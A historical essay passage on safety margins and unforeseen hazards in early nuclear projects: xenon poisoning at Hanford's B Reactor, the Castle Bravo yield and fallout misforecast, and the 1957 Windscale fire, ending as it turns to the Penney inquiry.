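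Accounts differ on who identified xenon as the cause. Babcock remembered Wheeler picking three candidate pairs and giving each to a small team. Babcock's team had xenon, but worked so slowly that the other two teams came over and finished the job. Marshall said that Fermi's group and Wheeler's both worked from the record of rod positions. According to a 1965 letter in Physics Today, Segrè told Fermi about work he had done before the war with Chien-Shiung Wu. They had found a xenon isotope with a half-life of 9.3 hours, but Wu had withheld the paper because it also dealt with fission. At least two physicists therefore already knew the poison's half-life, but nobody seems to have measured its cross-section.

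### Why a weaker pile hid xenon

About 6 per cent of fissions start the chain

tellurium-135 → iodine-135 → xenon-135 → caesium-135

The tellurium soon becomes iodine. Kotlarz (1976) gives half-lives of 6.7 hours for the iodine and 9.2 hours for the xenon, and adds that another 0.3 per cent of fissions produce xenon-135 directly. Caesium-135 lasts for about two million years and absorbs few neutrons.

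Xenon-135 disappears in two ways. It decays, at a rate λ per nucleus, or it absorbs a neutron and becomes xenon-136, which is nearly harmless. The second rate is σφ per nucleus, where σ is the cross-section and φ is the neutron *flux*, the number of neutrons passing through each square centimetre per second. If *F* fissions per second occur in a cubic centimetre and a fraction *y* of them lead to xenon, the number of xenon nuclei *X* settles where production equals loss:

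*yF* = (λ + σφ) × *X*

The number of neutrons that xenon absorbs per second is σφ*X*, which rearranges to

*yF* × φ / (φ + λ/σ)

The first part, *yF*, is the upper limit on the neutrons xenon can absorb. Each xenon nucleus turns into something else after absorbing one neutron, so the limit is about 6.4 neutrons per 100 fissions. The second part is the fraction of that limit that xenon absorbs.

With λ = 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per second and the modern cross-section of about 2.65 million barns, λ/σ is about 8 × 10¹² neutrons per square centimetre per second. At a flux of 10¹¹, only about 1 per cent of the xenon absorbs a neutron before it decays. The fraction rises to 11 per cent at 10¹² and 56 per cent at 10¹³.

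The project had planned its scale-up steps by power and cooling, but xenon's effect depends on neutron flux. Judging by its power and uranium load, X-10 at 1,000 kilowatts had a flux of very roughly 10¹¹, whereas B Reactor at full power was close to 10¹³. Between those two piles, xenon's effect rose from a percent or two of its maximum to around half. The Chicago pile, with a far weaker flux, would have shown almost no effect.

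Low flux hid a second symptom too. When operators shut down a high-flux reactor, its iodine goes on turning into xenon while there are hardly any neutrons left to destroy it. The poison then increases for about ten hours, which can make a restart impossible for a time. According to *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)*, there is no such peak below a flux of about 5 × 10¹². (Xenon also had a part in the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, as HyperPhysics' *Xenon Poisoning* mentions.)

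### What Wheeler suspected and what X-10 could not tell him

Poisoning in general was a known unknown. Wheeler's job at DuPont, which designed and built the Hanford plant, was to think of everything that might go wrong, and he had considered fission products. Smyth wrote that these nuclei were so unfamiliar that nobody could at first predict how much harm they would do.

According to Babcock, Wheeler calculated that the pile would be safe from poisoning if no single fission product had a cross-section above about 150,000 barns. The highest value then known for any nucleus was about 50,000 barns, which seemed to leave a threefold margin. Hanford's physicists later put xenon-135 at about 3.5 million barns, 70 times the highest known value and more than 20 times Wheeler's limit. Babcock remembered Fermi calling such a value almost impossible.

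Babcock was speaking some forty years later, and his figure for the highest known cross-section may be too low. *Fission Product Poisoning in a Pile* (Way, 1945), a report dated December 1944, lists gadolinium-157 at 100,000 barns and samarium-149 at 40,000, though the gadolinium value may have been new by then. Even 100,000 barns would have been within Wheeler's limit of 150,000, which was the most the pile could tolerate. The weakness was in treating known nuclei as a guide to unknown ones, since no law of physics kept a cross-section below that limit.

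Way also describes Wheeler's July 1943 estimate of poisoning. It covered stable fission products and long-lived radioactive ones, for which he assumed a cross-section of 23,000 barns, so it would have left out a nucleus with a half-life of nine hours. Wheeler remembered writing many memoranda warning that a poison might be radioactive. Both accounts may be right, since he probably wrote about more possibilities than he calculated.

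Wheeler and Babcock went to the X-10 pile at Oak Ridge, the obvious place to check, to find out whether its reactivity changed after startup or shutdown, but they got no answer. According to Babcock, the operators were a little embarrassed that they had not calibrated their means of measuring reactivity, which they had not thought especially important. That is understandable, since X-10's main purposes were to make some plutonium and to test the chemical plant that would extract it. Smyth says that research there concentrated on chemistry and the biological effects of radiation.

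The evidence may well have been detectable. Hanford's physicists measured reactivity in *inhours*, each equal to about 0.0024 per cent, and later found that xenon's maximum effect was a little over 1,100 inhours. One per cent of that is 11 inhours, a change that operators can detect with a well-calibrated control rod. Changes in temperature might have masked it, but the signal would have grown as X-10's operators raised the reactor's power. Babcock knew there might be useful data that nobody was collecting. He was senior enough to insist on collecting it, but he needed the operators' goodwill and decided not to "make any waves". In 1986 he still didn't know whether he had been right.

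### The extra tubes

B Reactor recovered because it had room for more fuel. The physicist Eugene Wigner's group in Chicago originally designed the reactor with 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont built it with 2,004. The people involved and those who knew them credit the change to at least five men.

In 1965 Wheeler gave the main credit to George Graves, a DuPont engineer who knew nothing about radioactivity at first and learned by asking blunt questions. Graves kept a book of possible crises and made people work through them. Wheeler said in 1996, in Web of Stories' *That Xenon and Iodine Business*, that Graves added the tubes after the two had talked about what fission products might do. The museum's *The Control Room* preserves a poem Graves's colleagues wrote about his insistence on "stuff to spare" in case the scientists had missed something.

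Bankoff (2004), an engineer who worked on the project, instead credits Hood Worthington, who led DuPont's design work. In *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, he says Worthington ordered one-third more capacity than the calculations called for, as chemical engineers normally did at the time. In a reply under the same title, Weinberg (2004), who had worked with Wigner, attributes the smaller design to a shortage of uranium. In 1942 their superior, Arthur Compton, had told them to manage with 200 tons, but more was available by the time DuPont took over. Weinberg had heard from one witness that Fermi first suggested 2,004 tubes, and from Wheeler that Graves made the decision.

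Babcock gave himself and Wheeler a share of the credit. They wrote a letter recommending the change, and Babcock put the case to DuPont's manufacturing managers on a Saturday afternoon, with Graves present. It was almost too late, because the holes for the tubes ran through heavy shield blocks that were about to leave the factory, and workers could not have bored them at Hanford. The managers agreed after learning that the extra work would take about a week, though Babcock said he was unpopular with them for some time afterwards.

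These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Worthington's third and the 25 per cent that Wheeler mentioned both refer to the same 504 tubes, which are about a third of 1,500 and about a quarter of 2,004. A general habit of adding capacity, a suggestion from Fermi, a memorandum from Wheeler and a decision by Graves could all have come before the Saturday meeting.

They differ more on the reason. The abstract of a Hanford report, *Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile* (1952), presents the spare reactivity as a provision for fission products that designers had anticipated but could not identify. When the interviewer asked Babcock what he had told the managers, he described small, ordinary losses and did not mention poisons. Engineers had added holes for instruments and made the safety rods larger, and the aluminium tubes had turned out slightly thicker than planned. He called these "niggling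 little things" that kept adding up, and compared spare reactivity to money in the bank, which could be spent on anything.

Babcock's account is more convincing on this point because it doesn't credit him with foreseeing the poison, though he had good reason to remember it that way. Wheeler was really worried, and this probably helped persuade Graves, but an argument about tube walls was enough to persuade the managers. Like a shutdown margin, the reserve of reactivity offered protection whatever the cause, provided the effect was no larger than the reserve. Its size seems to have come more from a chemical engineer's rule of thumb than from the calculations of the physicists, some of whom, according to Atomic Archive, had complained that DuPont was too cautious.

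### Checking Babcock's figures

Babcock said that the pile had about 2 per cent of spare reactivity in all, and that the extra tubes contributed only about a tenth of 1 per cent. Later Hanford reports make it possible to test this. Erkman, in *Notes on Xenon Reactivity Effects in Hanford Reactors*, reproduces the equation that Hanford used in the early 1950s. For a fully loaded pile at a steady power of *P* megawatts, without adjustments to even out the power between tubes, xenon costs

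4.43 × *P* / (1 + 0.00399 × *P*) inhours

This has the same form as the flux formula, and xenon reaches half its maximum effect at almost exactly 250 megawatts. At that power it reduces reactivity by about 550 inhours, or 1.3 per cent. The maximum reduction is about 1,110 inhours, or 2.7 per cent.

The equation helps to explain why the pile shut down at only 9 megawatts. It then held about 900 tubes of fuel, so each tube was producing as much power as it would in a full pile at 20 megawatts. At that level xenon would eventually have reduced reactivity by about 80 inhours, or 0.2 per cent, which was more than the excess of roughly 0.14 per cent measured in the last low-power test. Marshall remembered that the first load had taken the pile only "just barely over critical".

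Babcock's 2 per cent is believable on this evidence, since xenon at full power would use up about two-thirds of it. His tenth of a per cent looks too small to have saved the reactor on its own. In a full pile, that much reactivity is worth about 20 megawatts when the power is near 100 megawatts, and about 30 when it is near 200. But the extra tubes also spread the same power over more uranium, which lowered the flux and therefore the xenon. B Reactor reached 215 megawatts soon after all 2,004 tubes were in use. Starting from that figure, the two effects together imply that a 1,500-tube pile with a tenth of a per cent less reactivity could have run at about 140 megawatts.

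That fits fairly well with Babcock's guess that the reactor would have reached about 100 megawatts without the extra tubes. He would have accepted an estimate of 200 megawatts, but not one below 50. In December 1944 B Reactor ran at 125 megawatts with 1,595 tubes loaded, though it may have been capable of more.

Bankoff probably overstates the problem when he says that the reactor might have been inoperable, because xenon's effect falls with power and a smaller pile would have settled at a lower output. It would have made plutonium more slowly, since each megawatt of power made about a gram a day. At the planned 250 grams a day, one reactor needed 24 days to make the 6 kilograms in the Trinity device, and at 100 grams a day it would have needed 60. Wheeler thought that without the extra tubes the project would have had to build a new reactor, which would have taken months.

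With them, the delay was much shorter. Operators added fuel in stages and tested the predicted power at each loading. They discharged the first irradiated uranium around Christmas, and B Reactor reached its design power on 4 February 1945. By then, plutonium building up in the fuel had also added some reactivity.

Way's report of December 1944 was an early attempt to allow for poisons not yet discovered. She imagined a pile with a flux of 4 × 10¹⁴, about fifty times Hanford's, and listed 37 radioactive fission products with half-lives longer than a day. Most had no measured cross-section, so she assumed their values would be spread like those of measured nuclei, treating nuclei with odd and even numbers of neutrons separately. She estimated that the unmeasured products with odd numbers of neutrons would absorb more than xenon did. But she left the very largest cross-sections out of the estimate,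 on evidence that xenon-135 was the only fairly long-lived product to have one. The same method would not have predicted xenon in 1943, when no measured nucleus had a cross-section anywhere near as large.

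## Castle Bravo and its unexplained yield

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo on the reef of Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands of the central Pacific. It released as much energy as 15 million tons (15 megatons) of TNT, roughly twice what its designers expected, and no American test since has matched it. Within hours radioactive dust was falling on inhabited islands to the east, some of them 200 kilometres away.

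The errors in predicting Castle Bravo's yield and its fallout were largely separate, although a common account holds that the fallout spread too far because the bomb was too big. The designers underestimated the yield, for reasons that nobody has established. The fallout forecast was wrong for a different reason, which scientists worked out within about a week. The main safeguard at Bikini was distance, which protected people from the blast but not from the fallout.

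### The forecast and the yield

The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, gives 6 megatons as the highest yield anyone had predicted. The Los Alamos scientists Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say only that the yield was roughly twice the forecast, which implies a forecast of 7 or 8 megatons.

Either number is believable as the expected yield, but 6 megatons was not the upper limit the designers gave. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) cites a telegram that Los Alamos sent on 18 February, eleven days before the test. Scientists in the task force, the joint military and civilian body that ran the tests, had asked the designers for an upper limit. The designers gave 15 megatons, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations", and a much lower figure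 as the most probable yield.

The task force used the upper limit to protect people and the most probable yield to protect equipment. In December 1953 William Ogle, who led its scientific group, told planners to set the distances for aircraft by his own, higher guess at the maximum, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives in the explosion itself. It was a rough bounding calculation, and it worked even though nobody knew what was wrong with the expected value. But the yield reached the designers' upper limit, so only Ogle's higher figure left any margin.

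### The lithium-7 explanation

The usual explanation for the high yield concerns the bomb's fusion fuel, which contained two isotopes of lithium. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. Lithium-7 also produces tritium if the neutron is fast enough, but according to the standard account, given in *Castle Bravo at 60* (Wellerstein, 2014), the designers assumed that only lithium-6 would react. Bates and Chadwick found this explanation in internal Los Alamos documents as well as in popular books. One of the books, Richard Rhodes's *Dark Sun*, quotes Harold Agnew, who was at Bikini for the tests and later directed the laboratory.

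The history of the measurements made the lithium-7 explanation easy to believe. Fusion produces neutrons of about 14 MeV, and at that energy a lithium-7 nucleus is roughly ten times as likely as a lithium-6 nucleus to yield tritium. On the day of the test, a physics journal published one of the first papers on the reaction, in which G. M. Frye of Los Alamos estimated a cross-section of 50 millibarns. In July his colleague R. G. Thomas estimated 325 millibarns, give or take 75. An experiment late that year gave about 300, and the modern value is 302. The estimate had therefore risen more than sixfold in the four months after a bomb containing lithium-7 exploded with twice the expected force.

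The comparison slightly overstates the case, because Frye's 50 millibarns covered only one of the ways lithium-7 can produce tritium. Thomas also worked mostly from existing measurements. Bates and Chadwick add that by 1954 physicists knew enough about lithium-7 to have expected the tritium. The laboratory had most of the data but nobody had put it together, so even if the old explanation were right, Bravo would not be an example of something nobody could have foreseen.

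Bates and Chadwick say the lithium-7 explanation is false. Calculations with modern Los Alamos computer codes show that reactions in lithium-7 "did not contribute very significantly to the yield". Because this contradicted what they call folklore, they asked the Livermore laboratory for an independent check, and Peter Rambo got similar results using Livermore's codes. They accept that the designers of the early 1950s treated lithium-7 very crudely, but if the isotope contributed little, that crude treatment cannot account for a doubling of the yield.

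Bates and Chadwick have no firm alternative explanation, but they speculate that the designers may have used poor equations of state, the formulas that relate a material's pressure to its density and temperature. Few documents describe how anyone resolved the discrepancy at the time, and Bates and Chadwick conclude that the real reason for it may never be fully understood.

An outsider can check the history of the cross-sections in published papers and reports, but not the central claim. Bates and Chadwick do not say what share of the yield came from lithium-7, and they cite a separate laboratory report, LA-CP-24-10255, for the detailed calculation. The Livermore check makes a programming error unlikely, but it is less likely to catch a wrong description of the bomb, which would probably affect both sets of results. Still, the claim is modest, because finding out whether one reaction mattered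 is much easier than finding out what went wrong. Los Alamos also had no obvious reason to discard an explanation that its staff had repeated for decades.

### How the explanation survived

The physicists at Hanford could test their theories about B Reactor because it started again by itself. Bravo's designers had only a single explosion to explain. A newly revised cross-section would have raised their forecast, but many other errors could also have made it too low. To show that the cross-section was responsible, somebody had to recalculate the explosion with the right value and see how much the predicted yield changed. Seventy years passed before anyone published such a calculation.

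A reader of Wellerstein's 2013 post quoted the historian Lorna Arnold as writing that Los Alamos noticed the lithium mistake and sent a last-minute warning, which reached the test staff too late. This may be a garbled memory of the telegram of 18 February, which arrived in time. Wellerstein replied that the designers had probably considered lithium-7 but been unsure how well it would burn.

The cause matters because it determines the remedy. If a bad cross-section had doubled the yield, the remedy would be to measure every nucleus in the device more carefully, which is also what engineers might conclude from the xenon episode. If the fault was in the equations of state, or in something nobody has listed, better cross-sections would not have corrected it. The United States no longer conducts explosive nuclear tests, so nobody can repeat the shot to find the cause.

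Writers on catastrophic risk have also relied on the lithium story. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used Bravo to support their formula for flawed safety arguments, though the formula requires only a wrong forecast, not the lithium explanation. The fallout forecast is a better example for their argument than the yield, because the designers had named 15 megatons as possible when asked about safety. The fallout forecasters knew that they were uncertain, but the allowances they added were for the wrong things.

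### How the task force forecast the fallout

A bomb that explodes on the ground sucks up pulverised earth, which becomes coated with radioactive fission products and later falls back. Bravo was close to the worst case because about 10 of its 15 megatons came from fission, according to Wellerstein, and because coral breaks into pieces heavy enough to fall quickly, while still intensely radioactive.

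Kunkle, who worked at Los Alamos, and Ristvet, who worked at the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, defend the task force on most points but document its methods in detail. The forecasters treated the cloud as an upright cylinder 24 kilometres across, reaching from the reef to the base of the stratosphere about 18 kilometres up. They assumed particles would fall at about 1.5 kilometres an hour and drift with the wind at each height. From this they drew the area that ships and aircraft had to avoid.

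They then added three allowances. They counted the fallout of the first 12 hours, whereas earlier practice counted only the first 6. They included particles down to 70 micrometres across instead of 100, which doubled the area. And they let the plume widen by 15 degrees on each side instead of the usual 10.

Forecasters left out the part of the cloud that would rise above 18 kilometres. The prevailing theory was that debris in the stratosphere would stay there until most of its radioactivity had gone. At the assumed speed, even a particle falling freely from the base of the stratosphere would take 12 hours to reach the ground.

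The US Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory had tried another method some months earlier. It took the fallout pattern from a 1.1-kiloton surface explosion in Nevada in 1951 and scaled it up to the yields planned for the Pacific. Bravo was nearly 14,000 times as powerful as the Nevada test. Under the cube-root rule that the laboratory used after the shot, distances in the pattern would be about 24 times as great. The task force put little trust in extrapolating so far, from dry desert to wet coral and from one set of winds to another, and did not base its forecast on the result. Norair Lulejian, an Air Force officer, later claimed that a simple extrapolation would have stopped the shot. But Kunkle and Ristvet reproduce the laboratory's scaled maps from before and after the test, and both maps show the inhabited atolls well clear of danger, so this method would not have given a warning either.

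The belief that debris stayed in the stratosphere came largely from one earlier test. In November 1952 a 10.4-megaton device called Mike exploded at Eniwetok, another atoll in the Marshalls, and investigators could account for only about 5 per cent of its debris. Wellerstein points out that they had mapped the fallout only upwind, while the wind carried most of it north over open sea.

For some of those involved, fallout from the stratosphere was already a known unknown three months before Bravo. In July 1953, Harold Plank, who directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported possible fallout from the cloud's upper part. That December, participants in a study of worldwide fallout concluded that if Mike's debris had come down, "there was no fall-out measurement to detect it".

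The task force's weather officer, Elbert Pate, wanted to relax the rule that high-altitude winds must blow the cloud away from inhabited islands, arguing that the debris would stay aloft. His superiors kept the rule because nobody had proved this. However, they became less cautious about evacuation. Before the Mike test, the task force had moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship, but for the 1954 series it decided to avoid evacuations if it could, because budgets were tighter and Mike's fallout had seemed harmless.

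### A cloud too wide for the forecast

Bravo's cloud rose more than 35 kilometres. Ten minutes after the explosion, its head was 120 kilometres across and still spreading. The task force's commanders later estimated that the fallout source was about 160 kilometres wide, compared with 24 kilometres in the forecast. The cloud also contained coarse debris, and scientists found particles up to half a millimetre across on Rongelap, an atoll about 200 kilometres to the east.

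Dust began to fall on Rongelap three to five hours after the explosion. If the dust came from the base of the stratosphere or higher, as Kunkle and Ristvet conclude, it fell more than twice as fast as the forecasters had assumed. Alvin Graves, the task force's scientific director, wrote that the facts of Bravo did not support the theory that only insignificant fallout could come from the stratosphere.

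None of the three allowances covered an error in the width of the cloud. The extra 5 degrees, for example, widened the danger zone by about 18 kilometres at Rongelap's distance, but the zone needed about another 65 kilometres on each side, which would have put Rongelap and neighbouring Rongerik inside it.

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, told the press on 31 March that the wind had shifted, and Wellerstein repeats this. But the task force's own scientists reported that the important upper winds had differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error. Winds lower down did blow towards Rongelap, as the planners knew, but Kunkle and Ristvet argue that falling particles spent only an hour or two in them before the trade winds carried them back to Bikini. Photographs of the cloud support this. Still, at Rongelap's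 distance a 10-degree error moves the centre of a plume by about 35 kilometres, and the task force admitted that the error was in the wrong direction. The wind probably made the fallout worse without being the main cause.

The schedule may also have done some harm. The bomb was ready by 27 February, and the winds that day or the next would have been somewhat better, but the task force had orders not to fire before 1 March. Graves complained afterwards that he would rather have waited for good weather than for a date.

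Kunkle and Ristvet think the extra yield worsened the fallout on the islands but did not cause it. They compare Bravo with Union, a test of about 7 megatons in April, whose cloud was 72 kilometres wide after ten minutes. That was three times the width assumed for Bravo, so the islands would very likely have received some fallout even at the expected yield.

It is hard to say how much Bravo's unexpectedly high yield added to the harm from its fallout. The Atomic Energy Commission's aerial surveys indicated that a person who stayed on Rongelap throughout the test series would have received 180 roentgens (a unit of exposure to gamma rays) from Bravo and no more than about 11 from any later test. The later tests are a poor guide, since the winds differed and most of those bombs sat on barges, where the explosion lifted less solid debris. But they leave open the possibility that Bravo would have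 done much less harm if it had yielded the predicted 6 megatons.

### The danger area and the people outside it

The official Danger Area, a rectangle of about 540 by 240 kilometres, was meant to stop foreign powers from learning the yields, though people have often taken it for the zone where the task force expected fallout. Patrols had permission to attack intruders that did not respond. Officials drew the eastern edge just west of Ailinginae, a small atoll beside Rongelap, because an earlier proposal would have cut the Rongelap people off from Ailinginae's fish and breadfruit.

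The task force searched a separate fallout wedge, 30 degrees wide and 800 kilometres long, for ships before each shot. The wedge started from a source 24 kilometres across, so it had the same error as the forecast.

The men who fired the bomb stayed on Bikini Atoll. Shortly before the test, forecasts of nearly calm air at low levels suggested heavier fallout close to Bikini, so the task force moved its smaller and slower ships from 50 kilometres away to 80. The larger ships stayed at 50 kilometres so that they could talk to the firing party by radio and send helicopters to fetch it.

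The islanders had no comparable arrangement. In December 1953 the task force warned the US Pacific command of a remote possibility that fallout would reach populated atolls, but the command declined to keep any transport on standby. The emergency plan was to use the task force's own escort ships, which were hours away.

Jonathan Weisgall, a lawyer for the people of Bikini, told Congress in 1994 that the task force showed it knew of a danger when it moved its ships. Kunkle and Ristvet call the suggestion that the task force knowingly exposed the islanders "insulting nonsense", since the forecast put Rongelap some 65 kilometres outside the hazardous zone. They are probably right about what the commanders believed that morning. The earlier decision not to evacuate, which was based on a test whose fallout nobody had properly measured, is harder to defend.

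Monitoring might have made up for the bad forecast. An automatic instrument at a weather station on Rongerik, where 28 American servicemen worked, began to register radiation at 1:18 p.m. By 2:50 it had reached the top of its scale, a tenth of a roentgen an hour. The news reached the command ship at about 4 p.m., but officers there doubted it because an aircraft crew that should have been near Rongerik had reported clean air. The aircraft had flown a different route. That evening another crew did find contamination, and the commanders asked for a survey of the islands, but their messages sat in the ship's radio room for about twelve hours.

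The next morning Captain Louis Chrestensen, a radiation monitor, flew to Rongerik, measured dangerous levels of radiation and began to evacuate the station on his own initiative. A ship and a seaplane collected the people of Rongelap Island on 3 March, two days after the explosion. Nobody had told the islanders what to do about fallout, and Jabwe, their health practitioner, had closed the wells and cisterns himself.

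| Place | People | Estimated exposure (roentgens) | Evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap Island | 64 | 130 | 3 March |
| Ailinginae | 18 | 80 | 3 March |
| Rongerik | 28 | 78 | 2 March |
| Utirik | 154 | 17 | 4 March |
| Ailuk | 401 | 13 | no |

These figures, from Kunkle and Ristvet, exclude radiation from contaminated food and water. The groups add up to 665, the same number they give for overexposed "island residents", so that total apparently includes the servicemen and the people of Ailuk. The limit for task force personnel was 3.9 roentgens. Commanders did not evacuate Ailuk because they expected no medical harm there, although ships were available and leaving on 4 March would have cut its people's exposure by about two-thirds. Kunkle and Ristvet suggest that the commanders may also have feared accidents in the surf.

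Over the following weeks many of the Rongelap people developed skin burns, lost hair and had low blood counts. Kunkle and Ristvet have no doubt that the islanders, especially the children, suffered medically.

The fallout also reached a Japanese tuna boat, the *Daigo Fukuryu Maru* ("Fortunate Dragon No. 5"), with 23 men aboard. It was fishing about 137 kilometres east of the explosion and 40 kilometres outside the Danger Area, and radar searches before the test had missed it. The task force learned of the boat's exposure only from press reports on 16 March. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. American doctors, who were not impartial, blamed infection and excessive treatment, including dozens of transfusions. Wellerstein says the cause is still controversial.

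### Later shots

The task force fired five more bombs that spring. It kept the people of Utirik away from home until the series ended in June, and the people of Rongelap could not return until 1957. It had thus resumed the precaution it dropped after Mike, at least for these two atolls.

The test programme also began to measure fallout patterns that it had previously assumed. For Yankee, a 13.5-megaton test on 4 May, scientists improvised a survey of the open ocean, collecting water samples across a large area east of Bikini. This was the first time anyone had used the sea surface to map fallout, and it helped to settle an argument about where Bravo's cloud had carried its radioactivity. The naval laboratory had attributed about 90 per cent of Bravo's fallout to the wide head of the cloud, whereas an Air Force reconstruction based on Lulejian's model put 80 per cent of the radioactivity in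 the narrow stem. Yankee's fallout covered a broad area, as the naval version implied. In 1956 crews flew through the clouds of later surface explosions and found radiation five to ten times stronger in the head than in the stem.

The 1977 edition of *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a standard American handbook, still printed the Air Force map, which shows a thin strip of fallout running east from Bikini.

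## The Windscale fire and the filters added late

On the afternoon of 10 October 1957, operators at Windscale, a plutonium works on the coast of north-west England, found that one of their two reactors was on fire. They had been heating it that week to release energy that neutrons had stored in its graphite. This stored energy was a known unknown. Eugene Wigner, whose group designed B Reactor, had predicted during the war that neutrons would damage graphite in this way, but the operators did not know how much energy each part of the core held or how hot the graphite had to be to release it.

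The Windscale piles were graphite reactors like those at Chicago and Oak Ridge, and they had no containment building. Fans blew air past the fuel, uranium sealed in aluminium cartridges, and out through a chimney about 120 metres tall. According to Nuclear Engineering International, two tons of air went up each chimney every second. If the cartridges burned, the filters near the top of the chimney were the only barrier between the smoke and the surrounding dairy farms.

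### How graphite stores energy

A neutron newly released by fission has an energy of about 2 million electronvolts, and knocking a carbon atom out of its place in graphite takes only about 25. One neutron can therefore displace many atoms before it slows down. Some displaced atoms lodge between the layers of the crystal, leaving gaps behind. The damaged crystal holds more energy than a perfect one. When a displaced atom drops back into a gap, it releases 13 to 15 electronvolts as heat, according to DoITPoMS, a Cambridge University teaching site.

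An atom has to get over an energy barrier before it can return, which is easier when the graphite is hot. Minshall and Wickham, in *The Description of Wigner Energy and Its Release from Windscale Pile Graphite*, give the half-life of one kind of defect as

*t* = 0.693 / (ν × e^(−*E*/*kT*))

Here *E* is the height of the barrier, *T* is the absolute temperature, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The factor ν is about 7.5 × 10¹³ per second. Because temperature is in the exponent, modest heating has a very large effect.

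| Temperature | Half-life, 1.4 eV barrier | Half-life, 1.6 eV barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 140 years | 340,000 years |
| 100 °C | 21 hours | 1.2 years |
| 150 °C | 7 minutes | 30 hours |
| 200 °C | 8 seconds | 17 minutes |

The heat released warms the graphite, which speeds up the release. To match measurements on one sample from Pile 1, Minshall and Wickham assumed a stored energy of 500 joules per gram, with an activation energy of 1.4 electronvolts for its release. If all that energy came out at once, with no cooling, it would heat the graphite by several hundred degrees.

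Graphite irradiated at 135 °C stores only about half as much energy as graphite given the same neutron dose at 65 °C, because more of the displaced atoms return to their places during irradiation. Commercial power reactors run hot enough to release much of the energy as they operate, according to *Wigner energy in irradiated graphite and post-closure safety*. The Windscale piles ran cooler, and the most easily released energy collected in their coolest graphite, at the front where the air came in.

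### How annealing became routine

In September 1952 the temperature in Pile 1 rose while the reactor was shut down. This did no serious damage, but it showed that the stored energy could come out by itself. From then on, the operators periodically released it by *annealing*, heating the graphite so that its atoms returned to their places. They shut the reactor down, turned off the main fans, then ran it briefly at low power with hardly any cooling. Once part of the graphite was hot enough to start releasing energy, they put the control rods back in. If all went well, the heat then spread from one region to the next until the whole core had annealed.

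The anneal of October 1957 was the eighth or ninth in Pile 1. (La radioactivité's *Windscale accident* calls it the sixteenth, probably because it counts both piles.) Each anneal changed the graphite, so the earlier successes were weaker evidence of the method's safety than they seemed. Minshall and Wickham explain that low-temperature annealing left in place the defects with the highest energy barriers. When the reactor restarted, new damage moved more easily into similar sites because the old defects had disturbed the crystal around them. Some of the stored energy therefore became harder to release from one anneal to the next. The managers had also lengthened the interval between anneals, so more energy built up.

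Writers disagree about how much the British should have known. Singmaster, relying on a newspaper obituary of Wigner, says in *Windscale, Cumbria* that Britain knew of the effect from about 1950 and failed to take account of it, but this overlooks five years of annealing. Nuclear Engineering International says that the pile was built before the effect was known. Wigner predicted the effect before either pile was built, so this can be true only of the sudden release of energy, which the British first met in 1952. But it is fair to say that the operators were annealing a reactor whose designers had not planned for it. David Mosey, who wrote a study of reactor accidents, found that their only formal written guidance was a memo of fewer than a hundred words.

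### The second heating and the fire

The operators shut down Pile 1 early on Monday 7 October and began the first nuclear heating at about 7:25 that evening. By the early hours of Tuesday they had put the control rods back in. At about 9 a.m. the graphite seemed to be cooling, which suggested that the release was dying out before it had spread. At 11:05 they started the reactor again for a second heating.

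They were relying on thermocouples, electrical thermometers fixed at points in the graphite and the fuel. The designers had put these where the core was hottest in normal operation, but during an anneal the hottest fuel was further forward, near the cool graphite that had stored the most energy. The inquiry later found that some of Tuesday morning's readings were falling but many others were still rising. The second heating warmed the uranium quickly, and parts of the core probably became much hotter than any instrument recorded.

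Temperatures kept rising through Wednesday. This caused little alarm at first, because operators would also expect rising temperatures in a successful anneal. By about 10 p.m. one thermocouple in the graphite had reached roughly 400 °C. Overnight the operators opened dampers several times to let some air through, which cooled most of the core but not that spot.

At about 5:40 on Thursday morning, radiation readings in the chimney began to rise. The operators suspected a burst cartridge, a fault they had dealt with before. In the early afternoon they turned on fans to cool the core, which also gave the fire more air. The scanning gear for locating burst cartridges had jammed. At about 4:30 p.m. workers removed a plug from the front wall, looked into the channels and saw the fuel glowing red.

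Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, was at home looking after his family, who had flu, when his superior telephoned. He threw away his radiation badge so that nobody could send him home for exceeding the dose limit, and climbed to the top of the pile to look down through the inspection holes. Observers there saw a glow at the back of the core at 6:46 p.m., yellow flames at 8:00 and blue ones at 8:30. Tuohy thought that about 120 fuel channels were burning. Workers tried to push out the burning cartridges with steel rods, but the heat had bent many of the cartridges. Around dawn on Friday, Tuohy had carbon dioxide pumped in, but it had little effect.

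The remaining option was water, which the managers had been considering since the previous evening. Hot metal and graphite can produce hydrogen from water, and a hydrogen explosion might have blown out the filters. There was also some fear that replacing air with water would restart the chain reaction. But letting the fire burn was also risky, because the managers had heard that if the graphite got much hotter than 1,200 °C, it might release a further store of energy and set the whole pile alight. Tuohy also worried that the concrete shield around the core would begin to collapse.

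The hoses went on at about 8:55 a.m., aimed two feet above the fire, and at first nothing happened. Just after 10 a.m., Tuohy turned off the fans that had kept conditions bearable for the firefighters and watched the fire die. The fire crew kept the water running for another 30 hours.

The effect of the water is hard to separate from that of cutting off the air. Garland and Wakeford (2007), in *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957*, used weather records and measurements outside the plant to reconstruct the timing of the release. They found two main peaks, one from Thursday evening into the early hours of Friday and one from roughly 6:00 to 10:30 on Friday morning. Cutting off the air probably mattered at least as much as the water, because the second peak ended about an hour and a half after the water started but soon after the fans stopped.

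### What burned first

William Penney, one of the three men who ran Britain's nuclear programme, led the inquiry. He had a stake in its findings, since he was also the customer for Windscale's plutonium. His committee interviewed 37 people in ten days and reported on 26 October. Harold Macmillan's government published only a summary, and the full report stayed secret until January 1988. A journal has since reprinted it as *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017).

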